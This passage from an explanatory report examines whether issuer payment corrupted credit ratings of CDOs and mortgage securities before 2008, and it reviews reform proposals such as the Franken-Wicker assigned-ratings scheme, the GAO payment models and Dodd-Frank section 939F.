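The agencies said that when they adjusted the main model's results, they considered the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, none of which the model included. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the adjustments. The CDOs that received large adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths that the model missed, those CDOs should have held up better than the model implied.

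The agency also applied a looser default standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its published standard for AA. Griffin and Tang calculated that, with the adjustments and the looser standard combined, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating.

They acknowledge that an unknown factor could lie behind the adjustments, and because issuers paid for all 916 ratings, the data cannot show what a different payer would have done. Their figures also complicate any simple story in which adjustments caused the collapse. The draft reports them by type of CDO, along with the share of AAA tranches that the agency had downgraded by the end of July 2009:

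| What the CDO held | Average adjustment (percentage points) | AAA tranches downgraded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bonds | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Company loans | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 | 63.0% |

CDOs of mortgage securities received the smallest adjustments and did worst, while CDOs of company loans received the largest and did comparatively well. Among CDOs of the same type, a larger adjustment led to worse results, but the kind of assets a CDO held had a greater effect.

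Mortgage CDO ratings could have been unsound before the adjustment, even though the adjustments were small. The model took the credit quality of the securities in the pool as an input, so an inflated BBB rating on a mortgage tranche would make the CDO that held it look safer too. In an April 2007 email included in the hearing exhibits for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, someone at Moody's warned that if 15% of the underlying ratings were inflated, the effect on CDO ratings "would be significant."

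### Shopping against catering

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang used similar data to test whether the CDO failures came from ratings shopping among honest agencies. If each agency applied its own standards, a tranche rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a tranche rated AAA by only one of them, because it had met both sets of standards. In their sample of 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, investors evidently believed this and accepted lower yields on AAA tranches with both ratings. Those tranches later had larger losses than tranches with a single rating.

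Ratings shopping in its simplest form, where an arranger uses only the agency that gives the better rating, could not have been the usual practice, because arrangers usually used both agencies. Of the AAA CDO tranches rated by at least one of the two agencies, 84.7% by value were rated by both. Among tranches that had both ratings and received a AAA from at least one agency, 96.3% by value received a AAA from both.

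This agreement is strange because the two agencies' analyses differed. Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions that each agency used for the same 716 CDOs. The estimated default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and the assumed correlations by 57.2%. In a common model, these differences implied AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%, yet both agencies gave the same grade to the tranches that investors bought.

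Each agency tended to allow more AAA when the other's assumptions were more lenient. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P tended to adjust its own amount upward by 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted upward by 3.5%. The agencies did not share their work directly, but an arranger dealing with both could tell one what the other was prepared to accept.

S&P and Moody's each seem to have had useful information and given some of it up to match the other. Upward adjustments by either agency predicted downgrades, and where S&P had originally judged the loans riskier than Moody's did, it later cut the ratings further than Moody's did. Both agencies eventually moved back toward their own first assessments. These outcomes count against an honest explanation for S&P's move toward Moody's, which is that S&P had learned something its own model left out.

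Even this evidence is indirect, since the statistics do not record what the analysts intended. CDOs with two ratings may also have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. The result also does not hold in every market. Griffin and colleagues note that Benmelech and Dlugosz found some support for shopping among asset-backed securities, where tranches with only one rating had more downgrades. However, most tranches in that sample had two or three ratings, so shopping could not explain most of the collapse there either.

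The two call for different remedies. If agencies are honest, requiring issuers to disclose every rating they sought may be enough. Disclosure helps much less when agencies have already adjusted their ratings to match each other.

### Messages from inside the agencies

The Senate subcommittee had the agencies' internal correspondence, which the statisticians lacked. In August 2004 S&P staff arranged a meeting to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals." In another email among the *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* exhibits, an S&P employee complained in 2006 that colleagues had become so dependent on their top issuers that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome."

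Moody's managers watched market share closely. A 2003 email by Clarkson, who later became president, praised a group whose share of one business was 96% against a target of 95%. Its share of commercial mortgage ratings had fallen from 84% to 75% in a year, and he attributed the drop mainly to competitors easing their standards. In October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, a manager asked whether a fall in the agency's share of new CDOs from over 98% to 94% was a reason for concern.

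In testimony quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst at Moody's, said that after banks complained about his comments on their documents, Clarkson asked him to explain why he should not be fired. Eric Kolchinsky, the former head of the Moody's group that rated mortgage CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

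Testimony from people who left on bad terms deserves some caution, and so do the emails, because investigators chose the most striking ones from millions of pages. Griffin and Tang remarked in a 2009 draft that, of more than two million emails the SEC examined, only a few embarrassing ones pointed to misconduct. Some of the Senate exhibits show staff resisting pressure. In June 2005 an S&P employee told colleagues that the criteria were not negotiable and that "screwing with criteria" to win a deal endangered the whole firm. In July 2007 another wrote that he had never seen a more ethical organisation, and predicted that arrogance, not greed, would bring it down.

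The most useful messages show why an agency made a decision, which the statistics cannot. In 2005, while discussing the need to adjust S&P's mortgage model for the higher risk of subprime loans, research director Frank Parisi wrote that the firm could have released a new version months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share." (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, often because the borrower has not fully documented income.) Testing had already shown that S&P needed to require larger cushions against losses for several lower rating grades. The firm kept using an inaccurate model partly for commercial reasons.

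Staffing also failed to keep up with the number of deals. S&P rated about 700 mortgage deals in 2002 and more than 1,600 in 2006. By December 2006, nearly 1,000 of the deals its staff monitored had data more than a month old, and in February 2007 a member of the monitoring staff wrote that they lacked the resources for their existing work. The pursuit of profit could therefore lower the quality of ratings even when no analyst favoured a client, because careful monitoring cost money and brought in little new business.

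### An honest mistake about house prices

The agencies' explanation was that almost everyone had misjudged the housing market. Tillman (2007), testifying to the Senate for S&P, said the firm had used historical data going back in some cases to the Great Depression, but that some of it had proved less reliable than before. The housing market had also fallen further and faster than S&P expected.

Lower mortgage tranches were so sensitive to house prices that an error of a few percentage points in a price forecast could greatly change the number of expected defaults. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) describes a February 2007 forecast by JP Morgan analysts for 40 mortgage bonds rated BBB-. They expected 20 to default if house prices stayed flat that year and 36 if prices fell by 3%. Over the next seven months, prices in 20 large American cities fell by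 6.3%.

Observers not paid by issuers had made a similar mistake. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, warned about subprime borrowers but thought a nationwide plunge in house prices was unlikely. The failures were also concentrated in housing. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) attributes 64% of downgrades of structured securities in 2007 and 2008 to those backed by home equity loans or first mortgages. Issuers also paid for ratings on securities backed by car loans and credit cards, so payment alone cannot explain why housing did so much worse.

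Hidden problems with the loans also caused rating errors. Lenders and borrowers sometimes misstated incomes or property values, and an honest agency with false data will still give the wrong rating. CDO arrangers may have made this worse by choosing poor securities. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), by Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, uses data on the assets inside 528 CDOs. According to Griffin and colleagues, it found that the mortgage securities that went into CDOs did worse than those that did not.

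But the agencies had some warning of the danger. S&P published an article about overpriced housing, "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?", in September 2005, and its employees exchanged alarmed messages about mortgage fraud in 2006. Five months before the mass downgrades, JP Morgan forecast that half of the 40 bonds would default even if house prices stayed flat. An agency could reasonably have failed to predict that house prices would fall by nearly a fifth, but it is harder to excuse one that kept awarding AAA ratings on the old assumptions after its own staff had noted how much the loans had deteriorated.

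Lucas argues that error, rather than incentives, explains S&P's high subprime ratings. New subprime issuance fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and then almost to nothing. S&P therefore had no new subprime fees to earn by keeping old ratings high, but it was still slow to lower them. In July 2008, UBS analysts identified 257 mortgage bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all of them eventually did. On the day of the forecast, S&P still rated 39 of those bonds investment grade.

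Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, and that years of payment by issuers had let the firm prosper without it. He wrote some of the UBS research himself, so he is not a neutral judge of the comparison. S&P also had other reasons to delay downgrades. Each one was an admission that the earlier rating was wrong, which could help an investor in court, and the banks that had arranged the mortgage deals still bought ratings for other bonds. His evidence shows that removing the fee is not enough to make an agency accurate, but it does not rule out that fees affected the ratings S&P gave in 2005 and 2006, when there was a great deal of business to win.

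### Actual losses and the order of the grades

A downgrade is the agency's revised opinion, and agencies under public attack might have overreacted. Ospina and Uhlig therefore measured how much money investors lost. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), they followed payments on private mortgage securities issued up to 2008 until the end of 2013. AAA securities lost an average of 2.3% of their principal over that period. Subprime AAA securities did particularly well, and most of the losses fell on a small share of all securities. Ospina and Uhlig considered the misrating of AAA mortgage securities modest.

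Most AAA mortgage securities did not turn out worthless, contrary to common belief. Many that the agencies cut to junk went on to repay most or all of their principal. Market prices are also imperfect evidence that the ratings were bad. In April 2008, buyers of insurance on some of the weaker subprime AAA tranches paid between 5% and 42% of face value up front, but part of that price probably reflected panic.

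Still, 2.3% is a large loss for AAA securities. A *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* memorandum gives the historical expected loss as less than 0.05% for AAA investments and about 1% for BBB. The average AAA mortgage security lost at least 46 times the usual AAA rate and more than twice the BBB rate. One severe slump is not a fair test of an expected loss, but investors buy AAA securities largely for their safety in a slump.

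Ospina and Uhlig's average also leaves out CDOs, where the damage was much worse. By July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were intact. The agency had cut 31.2% to CC, a grade just above default, and another 3.9% to D.

Defenders of the issuer-pays model point out that securities with higher ratings still defaulted less often. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, found this pattern even in ten-year default rates for mortgage securities and CDOs. The institute concluded that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest.

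The finding shows that the ratings had some value, but it is weak evidence that they were accurate. Because the tranches of a security take losses in a set order, an agency can rank them correctly without knowing anything about the borrowers. Ranking securities from different pools is a harder test, and Ashcraft and colleagues found that the ratings missed some observable risk in those comparisons.

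Investors and regulators also used ratings to compare different kinds of debt. For that purpose, the default rate at each grade matters as much as whether lower grades default more often. *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (Treasury & Risk, 2011) describes a study of Moody's data in which 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds defaulted over a 30-year period, compared with 27.2% of A-rated structured securities, a rate about fifteen times as high. The study suggests that agencies were more lenient toward the types of issuer that brought in more revenue. However, the structured figure largely reflects the mortgage collapse, so some of the gap may be due to honest errors about housing.

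### How much of the failure payment can explain

None of these studies can show how much of the losses came from incentives and how much from error. A comparison of large and small issuers, for instance, measures the extra favour that large clients received. If an agency was equally wrong about everyone's loans, the comparison would not detect that mistake, whether it came from greed or bad data.

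A rough calculation suggests that the common mistake caused most of the damage in mortgage CDOs. In Griffin and Tang's draft, the average CDO of asset-backed securities had a cushion of 20.2% beneath its AAA tranche. Without the adjustment of 8.1 percentage points, the cushion would have been 28.3%. At the end of 2007, market prices implied losses of 71% to 81% on mortgage tranches rated BBB-. In a CDO made up entirely of such tranches, losses of that size would have exhausted either cushion, and even one of 40%. To protect investors, the agency would have had to reject the assumptions in its model or refuse to rate the CDO.

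The case for blaming the issuer-pays model therefore depends largely on why the agencies kept their assumptions for so long. Parisi's email is good evidence that S&P delayed a stricter mortgage model for the sake of market share, and the matching adjustments at S&P and Moody's make it hard to believe that either would have tightened its standards alone. But the stricter model might have underestimated a national housing slump too, and nobody knows how many AAA ratings it would have prevented.

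There is strong evidence that issuer payment, combined with competition for a few large clients, led agencies to rate structured products more generously than their own analysis supported. This combination probably also slowed the agencies' response to worsening loans. The evidence is much weaker that agencies paid by someone else would have foreseen the fall in house prices, or that investors who wanted high yields with a AAA label would have paid agencies to be stricter.

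## Proposals to change who chooses and pays the agency

Under the issuer-pays model, the issuer selects the agency and pays the fee. It also largely decides what the fee depends on, because it can refuse to buy a rating it dislikes. A reform can change one of these decisions without changing the others. For example, an official board could select the agency while the issuer still paid, or the fee could depend on how the bond later performed, regardless of who paid the fee.

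Who chooses the agency probably matters more than who pays it. The arrangers of mortgage securities had influence because they could take their next deal to a competing agency. An issuer that must pay a fixed fee to an agency someone else chose cannot reward a generous rating. Several proposals therefore still charged the issuer, from whom fees are easy to collect, but tried to stop it from choosing the agency.

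### The Franken-Wicker scheme

Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed the best-known American scheme for assigned ratings, in which a third party selects the agency. The scheme applied only to structured securities. The Senate passed it in May 2010 as part of its financial reform bill, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study instead. The proposal is usually called section 15E(w), after its intended place in the Securities Exchange Act. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the text.

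The SEC would have set up a Credit Rating Agency Board as a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry body with rule-making powers under SEC supervision. The board would have an odd number of members, most of them representing investors and not issuers. Issuers and rating agencies would get at least one seat each, and at least one member would be independent, so the board would need at least seven members, four of them representing investors. The SEC would appoint the first members for four years and then arrange elections. Members could not accept gifts or loans from agencies, issuers or investors, and they would have to withdraw from any matter involving a firm with which they were discussing a job.

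An NRSRO that wanted assignments would apply to the board for each category of structured security, with evidence of its staff and technical capacity. An issuer seeking a first rating would have to send its request to the board rather than to an agency. The board would select one of the qualified agencies and could not consider the issuer's preference. If the agency declined, it would have to give written reasons, which the SEC would later publish, and the board would select another agency.

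The text left the method of assigning agencies open, although many accounts describe the scheme as a lottery. The board had to consider both a lottery and a rotation, along with feedback from institutional investors and a mechanism for giving agencies more or fewer assignments according to past performance. At least once a year, it would evaluate every qualified agency on the performance of the securities it rated, the accuracy of its ratings compared with those of other agencies, and the effectiveness of its methods. The text contained no formula for turning an evaluation into a number of assignments.

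The issuer would still pay, and the fee would have to be "reasonable." Two clauses overlap on this point, since one requires the SEC to determine what is reasonable and another requires the board to define it. Agencies could set their own fees unless the board decided that rules were necessary. The board would cover its costs by charging the agencies.

Once it had its assigned rating, the issuer could buy any number of additional ratings from any agency. It would have to disclose publicly which rating came from the assigned agency, and it would be illegal to present a later rating as the assigned one. Agencies could still publish unsolicited ratings.

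### What assignment could achieve

The catering inequality compares the fee at stake, F, with the expected loss of reputation, p × R. When an agency is assigned to a deal, it earns the fee whatever grade it gives, so F falls close to zero. Some fee income remains at stake because the bank may buy additional ratings on the deal, or ratings for its other bonds, from the same agency.

*Regulating Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), an article in the *Columbia Business Law Review*, argues that assigning ratings by pure lottery treats the work of all qualified agencies as interchangeable. An agency with an assured share of the business has no reason to favor the issuer, but it also has little to gain by spending money on analysis that exceeds the minimum standard.

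Accuracy is hard to observe during a boom, so the board would struggle to reward accurate agencies with more assignments. Suppose a lax agency's AAA tranches fail only if house prices fall nationwide, and the chance of that is 10% a year. The agency has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of a perfect record over five annual evaluations, and in that case the board could not distinguish it from a strict agency by counting defaults. The board would have to judge the agencies' methods, which requires expertise comparable to their own.

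The board's power would also attract pressure. *Regulating Credit Rating Agencies* points out that after S&P downgraded United States government debt in August 2011, an official body might have been tempted to move business to agencies with a more favorable view of federal finances. Agencies would also have reason to lobby for board members sympathetic to them. Gold (2013) objects in *Rating the Credit Raters* that markets would treat an assigned rating as if the federal government had approved it. The drafters had anticipated this and required each assigned rating to state that the government had not evaluated or approved it, but a disclaimer may not achieve much when a government-created board has picked the agency.

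Another objection is that issuers could still buy additional ratings. The law professor John Coffee suggested that the three large agencies might give up their NRSRO status and sell only second opinions, which investors might trust more than the assigned rating. Issuers would then still be choosing the agency investors relied on. However, a purchased AAA beside an assigned A would at least warn investors that something was wrong, provided they saw both. Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, argues that the board would have to make issuers use the assigned rating.

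The scheme also needed enough agencies to choose from. DBRS (2011), itself a rating agency, told the SEC that only four or five firms could realistically take part and that they would have to share running costs of $300 million to $400 million a year. By its count, S&P, Moody's and Fitch had produced 94% of the 302,461 outstanding ratings on asset-backed securities. DBRS had an interest in the outcome, but not clearly in keeping the existing system, since it had produced only about 3% of those ratings and an equal lottery among five agencies would have given it 20% of the assignments.

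Dyess accepts that the board would create its own conflicts but prefers them to letting the issuer choose the agency. Comparing the two seems right, since the existing system has conflicts too. He also proposes a fund to help smaller agencies gain the experience they would need to compete. Still, assignment would have done little for investors if it had begun in 2006, because a lottery would have drawn mostly from agencies with the same mistaken view of house prices. Any gain would have come later, if agencies that no longer feared losing deals tightened their standards.

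### The GAO's seven models

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, collected other proposals. GAO described five in a 2010 report, and GAO's 2012 report counted seven, none of which anyone had put into practice. The five original models divide the three decisions as follows:

| Model | Who selects the agency | Who pays | What the pay depends on |
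|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | A clearinghouse, by lottery | The issuer, through the clearinghouse | A set fee, with penalties for poor performance |
| Investor-owned agency | The issuer, but one of two agencies must belong to investors | The issuer | Market prices |
| Stand-alone | Left open | Buyers and sellers of the security | The volume of issues and trading |
| Designation | Nobody; any agency may rate | The issuer, through an administrator | Bondholders' decisions |
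| User-pay | Left open | Everyone with a rated item in their accounts | Use of the rating |

**Random selection** resembles the Franken-Wicker scheme but covers all kinds of debt. The clearinghouse reveals the issuer's name only after the agency accepts the job, so an agency cannot accept only the issuers it favours. The clearinghouse then compares each agency with its peers on how much of the debt it rated investment grade has defaulted or lost substantial value, and on whether different types of securities with the same grade have the same yield. An agency that differs too much from its peers loses some of its business or fees.

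This removes the issuer's influence, but it gives agencies a reason to copy one another, because a mistake they all made would not be penalized in a comparison with peers. The yield test gives faster results than waiting for defaults, but it relies on investors knowing better than the agency. They may not, since they wrongly trusted CDO tranches with two AAA ratings.

**The investor-owned agency** model would let large, sophisticated institutions form rating agencies and control a majority of the votes. Other agencies could publish an issuer-paid rating only if the issuer also paid an investor-owned agency to publish one at the same time. The issuer could still shop for one flattering rating, but the investors' rating would be published too. The owners might hold the bonds their agency rates, or hope to buy them cheaply, which would create a new conflict of interest. The plan also set no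 limit on the number of investor-owned agencies, so issuers might be able to shop among them too.

Under the **designation model**, any agency may rate any new security. The issuer must give the necessary information to every agency that wants to rate it and pay the fee to an administrator. The holders of the security then decide, in proportion to their holdings, which agencies receive the money, and they decide again every quarter until the issuer repays the debt. An agency could therefore earn money without the issuer's approval.

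Only investors who bought the security have a say in where the fees go. Those who believed a harsh rating and stayed away have none, and those who bought may lose money if an agency downgrades their holdings. A strict agency could therefore earn nothing for correctly rating a bad security.

**The stand-alone model** would pay agencies from a charge on each sale of rated securities, at issue and in later trading, split between buyer and seller. No single issuer or investor could use its fee to buy a better rating. However, an agency's income would depend on the volume of sales, so it would still benefit from ratings that helped more debt reach the market.

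**The user-pay model** would charge any organisation whose audited accounts include a rated security, loan or contract, including those that have bet against a security. Auditors would withhold their approval of the accounts until the organisation had paid the agencies. Issuers would no longer pay, and it would be hard to use ratings for free, but the agencies would depend instead on fees from large holders, many of whom benefit from high grades. Auditors would also become responsible for enforcing payment of another industry's bills.

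The first of the two later additions, the alternative user-pay model, charges the users of ratings, which limits the issuer's influence but gives investors some. The second, the issuer and investor-pays model, splits the cost between the two sides. This weakens any single payer's influence, but someone must still decide which agency gets the money, and agencies will want to please whoever that is.

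GAO offered criteria that count against some of the models, though it did not rank them. Random selection has difficulty with two of these criteria. GAO warned that a uniform method of setting fees could drive out specialised agencies with higher costs, and said that no model should depend on a certain number of agencies taking part.

A more modest idea came from an SEC advisory committee around 2020. According to the trade group SFA, bondholders would vote on whether to ratify the agencies the issuer had selected. The issuer would still make the initial choice and pay the agencies. A vote might deter an issuer from hiring an agency that investors distrust, but like the designation model, it would exclude investors who had declined to buy the bonds.

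### Free riding and investors who want high ratings

Charging investors directly is the oldest alternative, and its main weakness is free riding, because each investor would rather learn a rating second-hand than pay for it. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $10,000 to each of 50 investors. Together they value it at $500,000, but the agency loses money if fewer than ten of them pay that $10,000.

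Preventing leaks would not solve the problem, because investors who don't subscribe can also learn from prices. If subscribers sell a bond after reading a bad report, its price falls and everyone else can guess why. Kurlat and Veldkamp (2011), in *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information*, argue that this can leave too few investors willing to buy ratings. Issuers may also decline to pay if they expect investors to pay instead. As a result, a rating might never be produced even if it is worth more than it costs.

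The government could force large institutions to buy a rating before they bought a bond. *Regulating Credit Rating Agencies* notes that this would extend the SEC's authority over investors as a group, who would probably fight it. Issuers could also offer to reimburse investors for the cost of a rating under certain conditions, and so regain the influence the reform was meant to remove.

Even if investors paid for ratings, not all of them would want accurate ones. Funds allowed to hold only highly rated bonds would welcome generous grades. An investor may prefer a harsh rating that lowers the price before it buys a bond, and an upgrade afterwards. SFA's *Nationally Recognized Credit Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Securitization* (2021) objects that investor payment merely moves the conflict of interest and could favour the largest investors. At a 2020 meeting summarised by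 SFA (2020), SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce said that every payment model "brings with it its own set of conflicts."

An agency paid by investors also faces conflicts of interest, but *Regulating Credit Rating Agencies* finds general agreement among scholars that these are much less severe than those of an agency paid by issuers. One reason is that holders, prospective buyers and short sellers (who profit when a price falls) want different things from an agency, while nearly all issuers want a higher grade. These differences offer the least protection when capital rules reward high ratings, because many large investors then want high ratings too. Egan-Jones tended to upgrade higher-yielding bonds, which suggests that an agency can respond to this demand.

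### What economic theory says about the payer

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2016), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, use one model to compare ratings ordered by the firm seeking money, by investors and by a planner who acts for society as a whole. Investors use the rating to decide whether to finance the firm. The quality of the rating depends on the agency's effort, which nobody else can observe. The agency may therefore be careless, a risk in addition to the bias studied in catering models.

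Ratings contain more errors when the firm orders them than when investors do, and in both cases more than a social planner would accept. But investors also order ratings too often. In an earlier version, Kovrijnykh and Kashyap (2013) found that whether firms or investors should order ratings depends on what everyone believes about the project beforehand. If a project is very likely to be sound, a rating can add little, and paying for one may be wasteful even if it is accurate. Accuracy is worth more when the project's quality is in doubt, as it should have been for mortgage securities in 2006.

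The planner in the model gives theoretical support to having a third party order ratings. However, this planner has no career, budget or bonds, whereas the members of a real board would come mostly from the investment industry. Another version of *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* finds that competition makes agencies cut their fees and effort, which is a further reason to doubt that simply admitting more agencies would help.

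Kashyap and Kovrijnykh ask which customer would get the most accurate rating, while Bongaerts (2014) examines whether alternatives to the issuer-pays model could survive in business. In his model, problems among issuers or investors lead issuer-paid agencies to inflate ratings. An investor-paid agency could correct this, but it loses income to three kinds of free riding and can rarely survive against issuer-paid rivals. It thrives and reduces rating inflation only under a narrow range of conditions.

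Bongaerts also considers ratings produced by investors themselves, and agencies that must invest in what they rate. Both give the rater a stake in being right. According to the summary service getAbstract, he concludes that making such alternatives compulsory might reduce rating inflation but would be impractical and far too expensive. The two papers are compatible, since investors may be the better customers even though an agency that serves them has trouble collecting payment.

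### A public agency

A government rating agency would avoid free riding because taxes could fund it and it could publish its ratings for everyone. It would also have no issuer to please, except when it rated governments. If it downgraded its own government's debt, or an ally's, it would face pressure from the officials who control its budget. Coffee suspects that European politicians' enthusiasm for a European agency came partly from anger at downgrades of European governments.

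*Regulating Credit Rating Agencies* doubts that a public body could pay enough to attract good analysts or keep up with new products. It also objects that taxpayers would pay for a service that benefits a fairly small group of investors. These objections are strongest against a public agency that replaces the private ones. Under a milder plan, the "government utility model", a public agency would publish an official rating beside those of Moody's and S&P. Investors could then see where the ratings differed, although the comparison would be of little use if the official analysts were poorly informed.

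An endowment could protect an agency from pressure by both customers and ministers. In 2012 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and its American counterpart proposed a non-profit agency to rate national governments. They estimated annual costs at $15 million to $25 million, which would require a fund of about $400 million. They never found enough donors and later dropped the project.

### Pay tied to later performance

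Another way to align an agency with investors is to make it lose money when its ratings fail, even if the issuer still selects it. The simplest method is to take back the fee. In the earlier catering example, returning the $0.5 million fee after a failure would lower the threshold for inflating a rating only from 2.5% to 2.44%, because the fee is small compared with the $20 million reputation already at risk.

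A larger stake would have more effect. At a 2% chance of failure, the agency in the example would refuse to inflate the rating only if it stood to lose at least another $5 million, ten times its fee. Requiring it to buy that much of the security could expose it to such a loss, but a $5 million stake in every mortgage deal that S&P rated in 2006 would have tied up over $8 billion, more than eleven times Moody's net income for 2007. This calculation is crude, but it shows why Bongaerts might consider such schemes too expensive.

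Penalties on future business, like those in the random selection model, need no capital, but they can be severe enough to matter only if a board or clearinghouse controls which agency gets the work. Performance pay that relies on these penalties therefore also depends on how agencies are selected.

Any penalty for error also gives an agency a reason to hide its errors. In a working paper, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) find that even the best payment contract makes the agency slow to acknowledge mistakes. To encourage careful work at the start, the contract has to pay less when the first rating turns out to be wrong, and a downgrade is an admission that it was. An agency that owned part of the security would also reduce the value of its own investment by downgrading it. Such a scheme therefore needs someone else to measure the agency's performance, using defaults and losses instead of the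 agency's own rating revisions.

### Experience with investor payment

The experience of the small American subscriber-paid agencies supports Bongaerts's doubts about survival. In 2011, SEC examiners found that seven of the ten NRSROs mainly used the issuer-pays model and that two of the other three had recently moved toward it. Hamilton, summarising their report, adds that this shift seemed to be happening in ratings of asset-backed securities, where the case for a different payer was strongest.

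Kroll had no outstanding ratings on asset-backed securities in DBRS's 2011 count, and it rose to the top of the market for new mortgage ratings only after it switched to charging issuers. Issuer payment helped a new competitor grow, whatever its effect on the quality of ratings. An investor-paid agency would have struggled to grow as much unless investors were required to buy its ratings.

In China, an association of financial institutions founded China Bond Rating in 2010 to sell ratings to investors, while the other domestic agencies continued to charge issuers. In principle, this gave investors an independent opinion to compare with the one the issuer had paid for.

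Fifteen years later, Chinese ratings were still concentrated at the top of the scale. *信用评级行业的结构性重塑* ("The structural reshaping of the credit rating industry"), a September 2026 Caixin column by the credit researcher Wang Jiachun, reports that 32.4% of 6,552 bond issuers were rated AAA at the end of March 2026 and another 32.2% were rated AA+. In total, 90.5% were rated AA or higher. By comparison, fewer than 1% of outstanding American corporate bonds were rated AAA.

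The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Chinese agencies grade issuers against others in China, while the large American agencies use a global scale. But even on a national scale, putting nine in ten issuers in the top three grades does little to separate strong borrowers from weak ones.

In March 2026, Chinese regulators began a campaign against inflated AAA ratings. Wang reports that agencies went from small, gradual adjustments to steep downgrades, and that issuers quickly had fewer chances to get a higher rating by switching agencies. He blames the industry's problems on technical defects, an unbalanced market structure and weak supervision.

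The Chinese figures cannot show what China Bond Rating achieved, since ratings might have been even more inflated without it. The apparent effect of Egan-Jones on S&P suggests that an investor-paid rival can do some good. But in China, issuers could still choose and pay the other agencies, and China Bond Rating did not prevent the inflation that regulators set out to correct in 2026.

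## Why no payment reform was adopted in the United States

The Franken-Wicker scheme for assigned ratings won a clear majority in the Senate but never took effect. Congress left the decision to the SEC, which studied the scheme and held a public meeting about it but did not write a rule.

### From a mandate to a study

The Senate approved the scheme by 64 votes to 35 on 13 May 2010, as Golobay (2010) reported in *Dodd Bill Amendment Will Assign Credit-Rating Agencies to Deals*. It also voted 61 to 38 for an amendment by George LeMieux, a Florida Republican, that removed references to rating agencies from federal statutes. LeMieux agreed with Franken that issuers should not pay for ratings, but he wanted the law to stop recognising the agencies, while Franken wanted an official board to choose among them. Congress could have done both, but opponents of assignment used the tension between the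 two ideas for years afterwards.

In June, negotiators from the two chambers met to merge their bills. MarketWatch's *House Considering Weakening Proposed Rules in Reforming Credit Raters* (2010) reports that Barney Frank, the Democrat who led the House side, proposed replacing the board with an SEC study. *Conferees bearish on Franken's Wall Street reform plan* (Diaz, 2010) describes the first compromise as an open-ended study that did not suggest any later action. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, did not want to alienate Franken. AP's *Lawmakers put off overhaul of risk rating agencies for Wall Street firms* reports that he insisted that the SEC give the Senate's plan "thorough consideration."

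The negotiators agreed to the compromise on 15 June. They accepted that the conflict of interest was real but said they did not know whether the scheme would work. Dodd said he liked the idea of a study because the problem was so complex. According to International Business Times' *Rating agencies dodge bullet in Wall St reform bill*, Moody's shares closed 6.6% higher that day and those of S&P's parent company rose 5.7%, as investors anticipated the change. Franken said the compromise meant more study than he thought necessary, but that "definite action will be taken."

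The think tank CEPR later accused Frank of arranging the delay. He did propose the study, but his motive is less clear. At the time he stressed a different remedy, telling reporters that the bill would reduce the agencies' standing because regulators would no longer have to use their ratings.

### The wording of section 939F

The compromise became section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the SEC to study the conflicts of interest in both payment models, the feasibility of assigning agencies to structured securities, ways to measure the accuracy of ratings, and other ways to pay for them. In assessing feasibility, the SEC had to consider constitutional problems and moral hazard, in this case the danger that investors would take less care because the government seemed to stand behind a rating. Its report to Congress was due by 21 July 2012.

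Next, under the US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020), the SEC "shall, by rule," establish an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate in the public interest" or to protect investors. The system must prevent the issuer, sponsor or underwriter from choosing the agency that gives the first rating. The SEC must adopt the Senate's scheme unless it finds that "an alternative system" would serve the public and investors better.

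The law says the SEC "shall" act, but the words that follow leave it room for judgement. DBRS argued that the SEC first had to decide whether any assignment system was needed, and that the Senate's scheme became the default only if one was. Any other reading, it said, would have made the feasibility study superfluous. SIFMA (2011), a trade association of securities firms, banks and asset managers, also opposed the scheme but described the rule as one the SEC "must undertake in 2012." It suggested that the SEC meet this duty by keeping Rule 17g-5, which already makes arrangers share their data with agencies they have not hired.

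SIFMA's proposal to rely on Rule 17g-5 is hard to reconcile with the statute, because an alternative system would presumably still have to stop issuers from selecting the agency, and the rule lets them keep doing so. The SEC could have relied on the rule alone only if it had adopted DBRS's reading of the statute and found that assigning agencies was unnecessary.

Section 939F set a deadline for the report but none for the rule, so SEC commissioners who disagreed about assignment, or had more urgent work, could leave the matter open without voting against it. Franken's description of the provision became more modest over time. In a Senate speech in July 2013, he said it had given the SEC "the authority to issue rules."

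### Divided investors

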